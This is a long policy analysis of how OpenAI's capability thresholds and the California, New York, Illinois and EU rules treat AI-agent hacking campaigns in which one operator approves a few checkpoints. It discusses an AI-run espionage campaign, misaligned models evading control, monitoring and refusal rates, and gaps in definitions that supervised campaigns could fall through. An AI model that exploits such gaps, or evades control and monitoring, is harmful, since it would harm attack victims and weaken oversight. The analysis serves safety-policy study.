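# Minimal Human Involvement and AI Risk Thresholds That Require Full Autonomy

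## Capability thresholds and campaigns with a few human approvals

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks. In these, each company names the abilities it would consider dangerous in a model, describes how it will test for them, and commits to protections once a model has them. Some frameworks, and at least one law, reserve a severe category for AI that acts without human involvement. One objection concerns AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with software tools. Agents can do nearly all the work of a hacking operation while one person occasionally approves the next step. Such an operation might do about as much damage as an unsupervised one and still fall outside the severe category.

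### What a safety framework commits a developer to

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published theirs, according to METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

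Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, which are stated abilities that oblige a developer to add safeguards or stop once its model has them. Regulators have also used a cruder measure, the amount of computing that goes into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Abilities track danger more closely than computing does, but the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry association, still calls them "an indirect proxy for risk" in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). An ability does harm only when somebody, or the model itself, uses it, so a developer writing a threshold has to decide how much human help to assume.

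In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas of ability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two capability thresholds in each. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI must then secure the model during development and have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold when it opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development too, whether or not it plans a release. It commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards.

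OpenAI first applied the Critical level to a model in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It restricted Astra's network and tool access, monitored its actions during training and testing, and paused internal work with the model that did not meet the stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. It released Astra two days later with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

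Developers adopt these frameworks voluntarily and revise them. Anthropic at first committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 it released a substantially changed policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and version 3.4 took effect in July. OpenAI said publicly in August that it was rewriting its own framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). California has meanwhile made part of the practice compulsory. Its Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that describes how they set their thresholds.

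### Why some thresholds mention the absence of a person

OpenAI's capability thresholds cover both what a model could "help someone do" and what it could do "on its own". The phrase "without human intervention" appears at the Critical level.

One argument for requiring full autonomy concerns skilled labour. A large hacking operation has usually needed a team, and few people can assemble one. OpenAI says it worries that Critical cyber abilities could lead to catastrophe "from unilateral actors", meaning people who would no longer need the team. A model that finishes the job with no help removes that limit. On this reasoning, though, the risk depends on how much skilled human work is still needed, and zero is only the easiest amount to specify.

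Another reason is that wording about the absence of a person fits a misaligned model, which causes harm on its own, better than a malicious user, who directs a model to cause harm. OpenAI plans for these two dangers separately. A human supervisor is a protection against a misaligned model, and OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments that could show a deployment to be safe. Supervision doesn't protect against a malicious user, because the supervisor is the one who wants the harm and any correction makes the operation work better.

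Full autonomy is also easier to measure. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can build tests that measure the potential for harm. Testing a model alone gives a clear result, because the model either finishes the task or doesn't. Tests of how much a model helps a person also depend on the person. But OpenAI also requires that the harm be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of about 2021, and it counts an outcome as new if its scale, its cost or the kind of actor behind it is new. An operation that used to take a team and now takes one person could meet that criterion even though a person is still involved.

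### An invented example

Suppose one person, the operator, directs agents against many targets. On each target, the agents work unattended for 3 hours, then wait while the operator spends 10 minutes reviewing their work and approves the next stage. This happens five times per target. These numbers are hypothetical and don't come from a reported campaign.

A campaign is a series of harmful operations against many targets, run for one purpose. A human checkpoint is a point where the agents wait for a person to review, approve or redirect their work. In a supervised campaign, agents do most of the work and a person acts only at a few checkpoints. GTG-1002, a 2025 espionage campaign, already leans in this direction. In its November 2025 report on the campaign, Anthropic estimated that AI had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical operations.

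The example leaves open why the approvals are there. The agents may need a person to correct their course, without which they would stall or pursue the wrong thing, or they may be able to manage alone and the operator is just cautious. The two campaigns could look identical to an observer but be classified quite differently under a rule about human involvement, depending on the rule's criterion.

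### What a model could do, and what it did

A capability condition is a test of what a model could do alone, however people actually use it. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is of this type. Its first part, which covers finding and exploiting unknown software flaws "without human intervention", is a full-autonomy threshold because a model meets it only if it can do the whole task with no person involved. The developer applies the condition to the model, ideally before release. If the agents in the example could have continued without their five approvals, the model behind them meets the threshold, and its safeguards apply to every user, including an operator who insists on approving each stage. Astra, for example, is a Critical model even when a customer checks everything it does.

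SB 53 contains a conduct condition, which is a test of how the AI acted in a particular incident, including whether a human took part. The statute defines a catastrophic risk by reference to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, and in which a frontier model behaves in one of several listed ways. A cyberattack is on the list only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon is listed without that requirement. Under wording like that used for cyberattacks, one meaningful human approval may put an incident outside the rule, even if the model could have done everything unaided.

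"May" is necessary because the statute does not define "meaningful". An operator who reads the agents' findings and redirects the agents has clearly intervened. It is much less clear whether clicking "approve" five times without reading counts as meaningful intervention.

The outcomes differ by case as follows, for a campaign that does enough harm to count.

| Could the model do the whole task alone? | Did a person take a meaningful part? | Full-autonomy capability threshold | Conduct condition |
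|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Applies | Applies |
| Yes | Yes | Applies | Does not apply |
| No | Yes | Does not apply | Does not apply |

A single law can also combine the two conditions. SB 53 requires a large developer to assess whether its model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and the definition of that risk includes the conduct condition. A developer could read this to mean that, at least for hacking, it has to test only for unsupervised cyberattacks.

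### The alleged gap

The objection concerns the last row of the table. The alleged gap runs from the date when a person working with a model becomes able to do a given kind of harm at scale to the later date when a model becomes able to do it alone. A full-autonomy threshold stays unmet throughout that period.

The gap begins when a person working with a model can repeat an operation across enough targets to reach the severity the rule covers. If together they can break into only one company, and only with great effort, there is no gap yet. How long the gap lasts is an empirical question. It could last years, or it could be so short that a developer testing for full autonomy would raise the alarm at nearly the right time anyway.

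Whether the gap leaves a model without safeguards depends on the rest of the framework. At OpenAI, a model that makes supervised campaigns possible might already be at the High level. It would then have safeguards before release and lack only the extra ones that Critical requires during development. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, was at High but not Critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, doubted in April 2025 that the High level would help in time. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he objected that its cyber threshold requires "automating", whereas AIs might "massively boost humans" before they automate anything. In a later post on cyber resilience, OpenAI used a broader reading, counting as High a model that can "meaningfully assist" complex intrusions, which could include intrusions directed by a person. The size of the gap at OpenAI depends partly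 on which reading applies.

Under a conduct condition, the problem persists after the interval ends. A full-autonomy capability threshold applies to a model once it can do everything alone, but a supervised campaign with that model can still fall outside a conduct condition for as long as operators choose to take a meaningful part.

### Where to draw the line

There are three positions on where to set the threshold for these campaigns. The first keeps it at full autonomy, on the grounds that a campaign that needs a person has a natural limit and that developers can test a model's unaided performance. The second uses a partial-automation threshold, which a model meets by removing a stated part of the human labour or cost, even if people stay involved. The coding-model company Magic, for example, has used a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs. The third uses graded autonomy levels, from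 human-operated to fully autonomous, each of which can have its own safeguards. *CAI Fluency* (2025) has a similar six-level scale for cybersecurity, derived from the levels of driving automation.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether approvals limit the scale of a campaign. In the example, every new target takes some of the operator's time. If the operator runs out of time after a handful of targets, a threshold that requires full autonomy reduces safety only slightly. But approvals do little to limit the campaign if the operator has time for a great many targets, can hire help, or can let a program do the approving.

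What the human adds matters just as much. If an operator adds almost nothing, that is evidence that the model can nearly do the job alone and will soon reach the full-autonomy threshold. If the operator supplies judgement that the agents lack, the model may stay below the threshold for a long time. The worrying case is an operator whose few minutes of work make a large difference. The agents cannot do without that work, so the model stays below the threshold, but the work takes too little time to limit the number of targets.

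The remaining question is whether a developer could test a broader threshold before release. The developer would have to measure uplift, which is how much better, faster or more cheaply people do a task with the model than without it. That means finding people with the right skills, giving some of them the model, and comparing the results. The results could depend on who takes part, how well they have learned to direct agents, and where in the work the checkpoints fall. A model might appear safe in a test that allows five human approvals but dangerous in one that allows six.

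## What company frameworks say about human involvement

A framework can exclude supervised campaigns by requiring the model to work alone, or by setting another condition that such campaigns rarely meet, such as the use of new attack methods. OpenAI's highest cyber level does both, so deleting the words about human absence would still leave most supervised campaigns out.

OpenAI's wording deserves close reading because the company has placed a model at that level and then released it, and because it has restated its thresholds several times in slightly different words. The wording is evidence only about OpenAI. METR notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that each company's policy is unique, and Magic's test of a tenfold fall in costs shows how much thresholds can differ.

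OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) contains the official definitions. Its December 2025 post, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, gives a second description of the High cyber level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, divides risks into tiers. In September 2026, OpenAI paraphrased the Critical cyber level when it placed Astra at that level.

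The table lists the clauses relevant to misuse. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, an exploit is a working method of attack that uses a flaw, and a hardened system is a well-defended one.

| Clause | Date | What the model can do | Must people be absent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High | April 2025 | Removes bottlenecks to scaling operations, "including by" automating them | Unclear, but probably not |
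| Cybersecurity, Critical: exploit clause | April 2025 | Finds zero-days and builds exploits for them in many hardened critical systems | Yes, for that work |
| Cybersecurity, Critical: strategy clause | April 2025 | Plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets | Yes, once someone has set the goal |
| Biology, High | April 2025 | Helps novices create known threats | No |
| Biology, Critical: expert clause | April 2025 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | No |
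| Biology, Critical: production clause | April 2025 | Completes the whole production cycle with connected equipment | Yes |
| Long-range Autonomy (research category) | April 2025 | Carries out a long operation, such as a cyberattack | Yes, nobody directs it |
| Cybersecurity, High, as restated | December 2025 | Builds zero-day exploits, or meaningfully assists complex intrusions | No |
| Cyber offence, Tier 1 | May 2026 | Helps with operations that use known methods | No |
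| Cyber offence, Tier 2 | May 2026 | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations | No |
| Cyber offence, Tier 3 | May 2026 | Meets either Critical cyber clause | Yes, as in those clauses |
| Cybersecurity, Critical, as restated | September 2026 | Finds unknown flaws and exploits them in many well-protected systems | Not from every step |

### Whether the High level requires automation

A model reaches High in cybersecurity under OpenAI's framework if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". For example, it might automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

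If those two items are the complete list, only automation counts. A model that let one hacker do the work of five, while the hacker stayed in charge, would stay below High. If they are examples, removing any bottleneck counts, including a shortage of skilled staff.

The ordinary meaning of "including" favours treating them as examples. So does OpenAI's description of the cybersecurity category as a whole, which covers a model's ability "to assist in the development of tools and executing operations" and so implies that the model is helping someone.

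The best evidence that High does not require a model to act without human direction is OpenAI's separate list of research categories, which are abilities it studies but does not yet track with thresholds. One is Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough to realise a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". OpenAI would have had little reason to list this ability separately if High already required it. The ability was part of a broader category, Model Autonomy, until OpenAI split that category up in 2025. The company explained that its account of how the ability leads to harm was not yet mature enough for full tracking. When a model is at High or Critical in any tracked category, the entry for Long-range Autonomy calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment, so the entry mainly concerns what the model might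 do by itself.

The narrower reading also has some support. Both items after "including by" are forms of automation, and OpenAI describes the danger at this level as "significantly automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". Stein-Perlman read the clause that way in 2025, and a reviewer inside OpenAI could do the same without contradicting the text.

In the hypothetical campaign from the previous section, the agents work for 15 hours on each target and the operator works for 50 minutes. On the broad reading, the model they use probably reaches OpenAI's High threshold, because one person now does work that used to need a team. On the narrow reading, whether it reaches High depends on whether an operation with five human approvals is still automated "end-to-end", and OpenAI sets no limit on the number of approvals.

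The broad reading also has a weakness, because OpenAI doesn't specify how much of a bottleneck a model must remove. A model that cut a team from ten people to eight would ease a constraint on scaling, but few people would call that High. Magic's tenfold figure prevents this kind of dispute, as does the comparison with human assistants that OpenAI uses for AI research.

### Two routes to the Critical level

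A model needs to meet only one of the two Critical clauses for cybersecurity. Under the exploit clause, it must be able to find zero-days and develop working exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention". That phrase covers only finding flaws and building exploits, not the rest of a campaign, such as choosing victims or deciding what to do with stolen data. A model can therefore meet the clause even if people direct every campaign that uses it. The ability to run an enormous campaign through flaws that are already public does not count toward the clause.

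OpenAI limits human involvement differently in the strategy clause, which requires the model to devise and execute novel attack strategies from beginning to end "given only a high level desired goal". The clause allows a person to set the goal but not to help further, so it is better suited to operations with human checkpoints than a ban on intervention would be. An operator who clicks "approve" without reading gives the agents almost no information beyond the original goal, so the operation is still evidence of what the model can do from a goal alone. But an operator who redirects the agents after a dead end has supplied part of the strategy.

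Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, another research category, covers a model that survives, gathers resources and commits serious crimes, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". Here too, a person can start the operation and the model still counts as autonomous in OpenAI's sense.

Supervised campaigns also face a separate novelty requirement. The strategy clause covers only new attack strategies, and the exploit clause covers only unknown flaws. OpenAI reasons that novel operations generally pose the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. Even if OpenAI deleted "without human intervention", a campaign in which agents and one operator used familiar methods against a thousand companies would not make the model Critical, however little the operator did.

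This seems deliberate, since OpenAI reserves Critical for new kinds of threat. Arguing that supervised campaigns belong at Critical therefore requires showing that enough scale in one person's hands is itself a new kind of threat, and not just changing the wording about human involvement.

### The biology thresholds count help given to people

OpenAI took a different approach to biological and chemical weapons, defining the High threshold by uplift, or how much a model helps a novice. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the relevant field.

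A model reaches OpenAI's highest risk level for biology, Critical, if it either enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to tools and equipment, completes the whole production cycle "without human intervention". OpenAI therefore doesn't require a danger to be fully autonomous to be Critical.

OpenAI's testing matches its framework's wording. In the framework's example, the company tests both how useful a model's information would be to someone making a weapon and how well the model works directly with relevant tools.

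One plausible reason for the difference between the two fields is that making a biological weapon involves physical work. A developer writing a threshold for it has to imagine a person in a laboratory, whereas a hacking operation can take place entirely on computers, so full automation is natural to picture. This may explain why the thresholds differ, but it is a weaker justification for the difference, because a hacker can also be dangerous with partial help.

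The expert clause would apply to hacking with few changes. A model could count as Critical if it enabled a skilled hacker to mount a highly dangerous new kind of attack. This would cover a human operator supervising a campaign, but only if the attack was new. To cover an ordinary operator repeating known attacks, OpenAI would need something closer to the novice clause, with a stated baseline and some measure of scale.

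### OpenAI's later accounts of the High level

In December 2025 OpenAI said that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity. It defined this as the ability either to develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into practice systems to retrieve hidden text, had risen from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November.

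The second alternative allows human involvement and so supports the broad reading. But it is narrower than the official clause because the intrusions must be complex, stealthy and aimed at real-world effects. A noisy campaign against hundreds of badly defended small firms might remove a bottleneck under the official clause but fit neither alternative in the explanation. The first alternative is also stricter than the official clause, which covers "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities and doesn't require them to be unknown.

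OpenAI presented this as an explanation of the existing threshold, not an amendment, so both descriptions still apply. They only partly match, which leaves it unclear how OpenAI will classify a model that mostly helps people. The following February, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's May 2026 tiers come closer to settling whether a supervised campaign can count. For cyber offence, OpenAI defines Tier 2 as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" through the removal of bottlenecks to scaling, again "including" the two kinds of automation from the High clause. An organisation consists of people, so automation here is a way of making people more capable. If OpenAI regards Tier 2 as equivalent to High, as the shared wording suggests, then a supervised campaign can count. A lone operator presumably counts as a very small organisation, although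 OpenAI doesn't specify this.

Tier 1 is more troubling. It covers a model that offers no more than public resources do, and also one that may give "material technical assistance" to active operations that use known methods. OpenAI's examples include "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations" and advice that helps a campaign to last longer, so a model could assist an attack on many organisations and remain in the lowest tier. Tier 2 differs from Tier 1 in whether the model removes a bottleneck or merely helps, not in the number of victims. A reviewer could argue either way about the invented campaign, and I would not expect two reviewers to agree on it without a stated amount of labour saved.

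Tier 3 reproduces the two Critical clauses, and OpenAI's examples stress independence, such as self-directed campaigns and operations that continue from start to finish without human intervention. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI does grade autonomy in its tiers for loss of control, which means people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model. Those tiers, which OpenAI calls exploratory, rise from completing complex tasks reliably to outperforming the best experts while operating alone for long periods. They address a model that escapes its developer's control, so they offer little help in classifying a model that does exactly what a criminal asks.

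The tiers have less direct consequences than the Preparedness Framework's levels. OpenAI writes that it tailors safety measures to a model's capability and deployment and will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but it does not list safeguards for each tier. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks. The Tier 2 wording is good evidence of how OpenAI understands High, but it doesn't replace the High clause.

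### What OpenAI claimed about Astra

When OpenAI placed Astra at Critical on 1 September, it explained the threshold in plainer language than its framework uses. It wrote that, given suitable tools, the model could discover unknown flaws and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems "without a person guiding each step".

A model that needs guidance at three steps out of ten works without a person guiding each step, but it does not work "without human intervention". If OpenAI's test were only that no person guides each step, the models behind many supervised campaigns would pass it, and OpenAI would have had to apply Critical safeguards earlier.

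I think the phrase is a loose simplification. In the same announcement, OpenAI reproduces both official clauses and states that either is sufficient. Its safety overview for the release two days later repeats the simpler wording. When the company introduced another model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November, The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* explained the model's Critical rating with the exploit clause, including the condition that humans not be involved. Still, a reader who knows only the September wording would think the threshold easier to reach than it is.

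The plain version also leaves out the strategy clause. OpenAI did not say which clause Astra had met, but the evidence it described concerns finding flaws and building exploits, which the exploit clause covers. The designation therefore doesn't establish that Astra can plan and carry out a whole campaign from a goal alone. A model could be Critical on this evidence and still do better with an operator at the checkpoints.

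The Critical threshold depends on what a model can do alone, but much of the protection it triggers is against human misuse. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model rated High. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first and planned to give defenders wider access later.

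In principle, this should matter little to an outside operator, because OpenAI already requires robust safeguards against misuse before it releases a model at High. In practice, the operator of a supervised campaign would have encountered weaker refusals from Sol than from Astra. The Critical label can explain only part of that difference. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch, and it might have improved Astra's refusals anyway.

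### How much the exact words decide

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, applies these clauses by reviewing test results and other evidence and forming what the company calls a holistic judgement. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The group could recommend classifying a model as High because of what supervised campaigns had done with it, even if the narrow reading of "including by" would exclude the model.

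OpenAI also leans towards caution when its evidence is incomplete, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. In the clearest case, Astra, it tightened its controls in August, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model was Critical.

That practice narrows the gap for an almost autonomous model, because it is hard to rule out that such a model can work alone. It does much less when the agents plainly need an operator. If tests show that a model gets stuck without a person's judgement, OpenAI can confidently rule out the exploit and strategy clauses, even if that judgement takes only a few minutes per target. Whether the model has safeguards then depends entirely on the High threshold, and so on the unsettled meaning of "bottleneck".

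### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios reported on 18 August 2026 that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. Two weeks later OpenAI designated Astra under the old clauses.

OpenAI does not appear to have released the new version of its Preparedness Framework by 22 November. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. The safety posts OpenAI listed between 7 October and 9 November include one on stopping AI workloads and one on detecting misalignment, but no new Preparedness Framework.

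OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, comes closest to a replacement. It is organised by the stages of a model's life, from research through internal use to public release, and none of its headings concerns capability thresholds. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, and more on the model's alignment, automated filters and later investigation of users after release.

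In that document, OpenAI says it needs strict controls during training partly because models take huge numbers of actions that no human reviews individually. To find misuse after release, its investigators combine AI agents with human reviewers, who can connect activity across several accounts. This monitoring suits a supervised campaign well, because it depends on what users do with the model and works the same way whether or not a person approves each stage.

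## Laws that apply only when no human is meaningfully involved

OpenAI's reviewers can rate a model High after weighing everything they know about how people use it. A developer deciding what it must assess and report under California's SB 53 must instead apply a fixed definition, which for hacking depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved. New York and Illinois have since enacted the same wording.

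### What SB 53 covers and what depends on it

Under SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" must involve a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, not counting a fall in a company's share price. The risk must also be foreseeable, and the developer's work with a frontier model (one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations) must contribute materially to the harm.

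The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

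Summaries of the law sometimes obscure this structure. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty and damage figures as a fourth item, which makes the law look broader than it is. In the statute, the figures apply to every item, so a billion-dollar attack that a person directed isn't a catastrophic risk just because of its cost.

Most of the act's duties refer to this definition. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must address catastrophic risk in the safety frameworks they must publish. They must also summarise their assessments of it when they release a model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries about models they use internally. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk, to the office within 15 days of discovering it. The act also forbids materially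 false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who warn of it.

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The law doesn't ban the release of a dangerous model or make its developer pay for an attack. When a supervised campaign falls outside the definition, the state mostly loses information.

The condition affects assessments and reports differently. In an assessment, the developer has to consider what might foreseeably happen. If its model could run a whole campaign alone, some user may well let it, so the condition works almost like a full-autonomy capability threshold. In a report, the developer has to consider what did happen, and an attack falls outside the definition if a human operator played a meaningful part. Such an attack doesn't fit the other kinds of critical safety incident either, because they concern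 access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), loss of control, and models that deceive their developers.

### Why help with weapons counts and help with hacking does not

Lawmakers partly explained why they treated the two differently. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the whole list on the grounds that each item used to require expert knowledge. By its account, a search engine might lead someone to facts about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can guide that person through making one. A large cyberattack once needed a skilled computer scientist, but a frontier model can write the malicious code and find the weaknesses. The committee added that models can commit crimes because they can operate "with minimal or no human prompting".

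This explains why the committee worried about autonomy, but not why expert help should matter less for a hacker than for someone making a weapon, since in both cases the committee was concerned that the user no longer needs the expertise.

One possible defence of requiring autonomy for hacking but not for weapons of mass destruction is that hacking is much more common. Many criminals will use AI somewhere in their work, and a law that counted any assistance might treat ordinary crime as catastrophic risk. But the damage floor and the requirement that the developer's work contribute materially already exclude ordinary crime. A stronger defence is that the model's role is easier to prove when no one supervised the attack. After a large attack by skilled people, investigators would struggle to show how much of the damage depended on the model. The same difficulty arises with weapons, though,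 and the legislature accepted it there.

### From "limited" to "no meaningful"

Earlier bills treated hacking differently. SB 1047, California's first attempt, had separate provisions for cyberattacks and for other crimes, and only the crime provision depended on how much a human was involved. In the June 2024 version, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the cyber provision covered attacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, "either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents". The crime provision covered a model "autonomously" committing a serious or violent felony.

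The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), replaced "autonomously" with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Its cyber provision still had no such condition, and covered a model that conducted "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure or gave precise instructions for them. A further provision covered other harms of comparable gravity. Developers would also have had to report unauthorised use of a model that enabled a critical harm, whoever was directing it.

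Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his message, as the committee later quoted it, he objected to regulating models by their size and cost rather than by where people use them. The message doesn't mention human involvement, so it doesn't explain the changes SB 53's drafters made next. They put cyberattacks in the same item as the other crimes, applied the condition on human involvement to both, and tightened it from "limited" to "no meaningful" involvement. They also dropped the series of attacks and the provision for comparable harms. The committee lists many amendments that narrowed SB 53 to meet opposition, including one that merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of catastrophic risk, but doesn't mention the wording on human involvement.

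New York made a similar change on its own. An early print of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, published by the New York State Senate, required "limited human intervention", but the version the legislature passed in 2025 required "no meaningful human intervention". Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it entirely with California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), she and the sponsor agreed to replace much of the text. The amended act, as published by the New York State Senate (2026), contains California's phrase word for word. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

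Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), whose engrossed text has the same phrase. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the final definition as "virtually identical" to those in California and New York. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

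| Text | Human involvement allowed in a cyberattack | Human involvement allowed in other crimes | Damage floor | Can several attacks be added together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Any, if the target is critical infrastructure | None ("autonomously") | $500 million | Yes, for cyberattacks |
| SB 1047, final (vetoed) | Any, if the target is critical infrastructure | "Limited" | $500 million | Yes, for cyberattacks |
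| RAISE Act, early print | "Limited", if the attack is a crime | "Limited" | $1 billion | Not specified |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | None that is "meaningful", if the attack is a crime | None that is "meaningful" | $1 billion | Not specified |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | None that is "meaningful" | None that is "meaningful" | Over $1 billion | Only if they form a "single incident" |

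The change from "limited" to "meaningful" can affect whether a law covers a supervised campaign. In the hypothetical example, the operator spends 50 minutes on each target, about 5 per cent of the total time. That is limited involvement in the ordinary sense, so SB 1047's crime provision would have covered it. Under the later laws, someone would have to argue that the 50 minutes were not meaningful involvement.

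The loss of the words about related attacks may matter as much. The operator's campaign could cost 1,000 companies $2 million each, or $2 billion in total, but if each break-in is its own incident, none comes near the floor. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so a court could treat a campaign with one operator and one purpose as a single incident. The developer could argue in reply that the legislature had wording for related attacks in 2024 and left it out in 2025. A campaign of many modest thefts could therefore fall outside the law even if no person was involved.

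### The European alternative

The European Union has a rule for hacking that applies whether or not a human is meaningfully involved. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks, including hacking, that signatories must always examine. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, notes that signatories must follow a structured process to identify such risks at each major decision, such as a release or a large training run.

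The code defines the risk of cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. Its examples include automating the discovery of flaws and scaling up attacks. It treats loss of control as a separate risk, so its definition of cyber offence didn't need to require the absence of a person. A model that let one operator do the work of a team would lower a barrier and scale up attacks, even if the operator approved its actions.

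The code also uses vague terms. It doesn't quantify "significantly", and a campaign of simple attacks on badly defended firms might be large without being sophisticated. But the vagueness is about how much a model helps, which a developer can at least try to measure, rather than what an operator was thinking during a ten-minute review.

A company that follows the code may therefore assess supervised campaigns even though California doesn't require it to. OpenAI wrote its governance framework for both regimes, and the framework's Tier 2 covers help given to small organisations. This partly fills the gap in assessments, but incident reports to California still depend on the state's own definition.

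### Whether a ten-minute approval is meaningful

SB 53's definition covers an attack only if there is no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, so any one of these excludes it. "Meaningful" approval can be interpreted in at least three ways.

A ten-minute review after three hours of agent activity looks slight if the test is the amount of human work, though five such reviews on every target add up. If the test is influence, the length of a review hardly matters, because an operator can redirect the agents in two minutes or skim for ten and change nothing. Under the influence test, each of the five approvals might need to be assessed separately.

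The remaining possibility is that only protective involvement counts. In AI policy, "oversight" and "supervision" usually mean checks that stop a system from doing harm, and a criminal who approves the next stage of a theft provides no such check. The act gives this reading some support. The legislature's findings mention AI-enabled hacking as an example of catastrophic risk from malicious use and malfunction, and the act instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, as AGORA's copy of the text shows. If the operator's approvals excluded every directed attack from the definition, the law would leave out much of the hacking that the findings describe.

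But this reading doesn't fit the wording well. "Intervention" can mean helping as well as preventing. When the legislature cared whose control was at stake, it named the people, as in the item on a model that evades "its frontier developer or user", but it named nobody here. If a criminal's involvement never counted, the condition would exclude little except attacks that well-meaning people supervised. The committee's remark about "minimal or no" prompting also suggests lawmakers had in mind an AI acting mostly by itself, whoever owned it.

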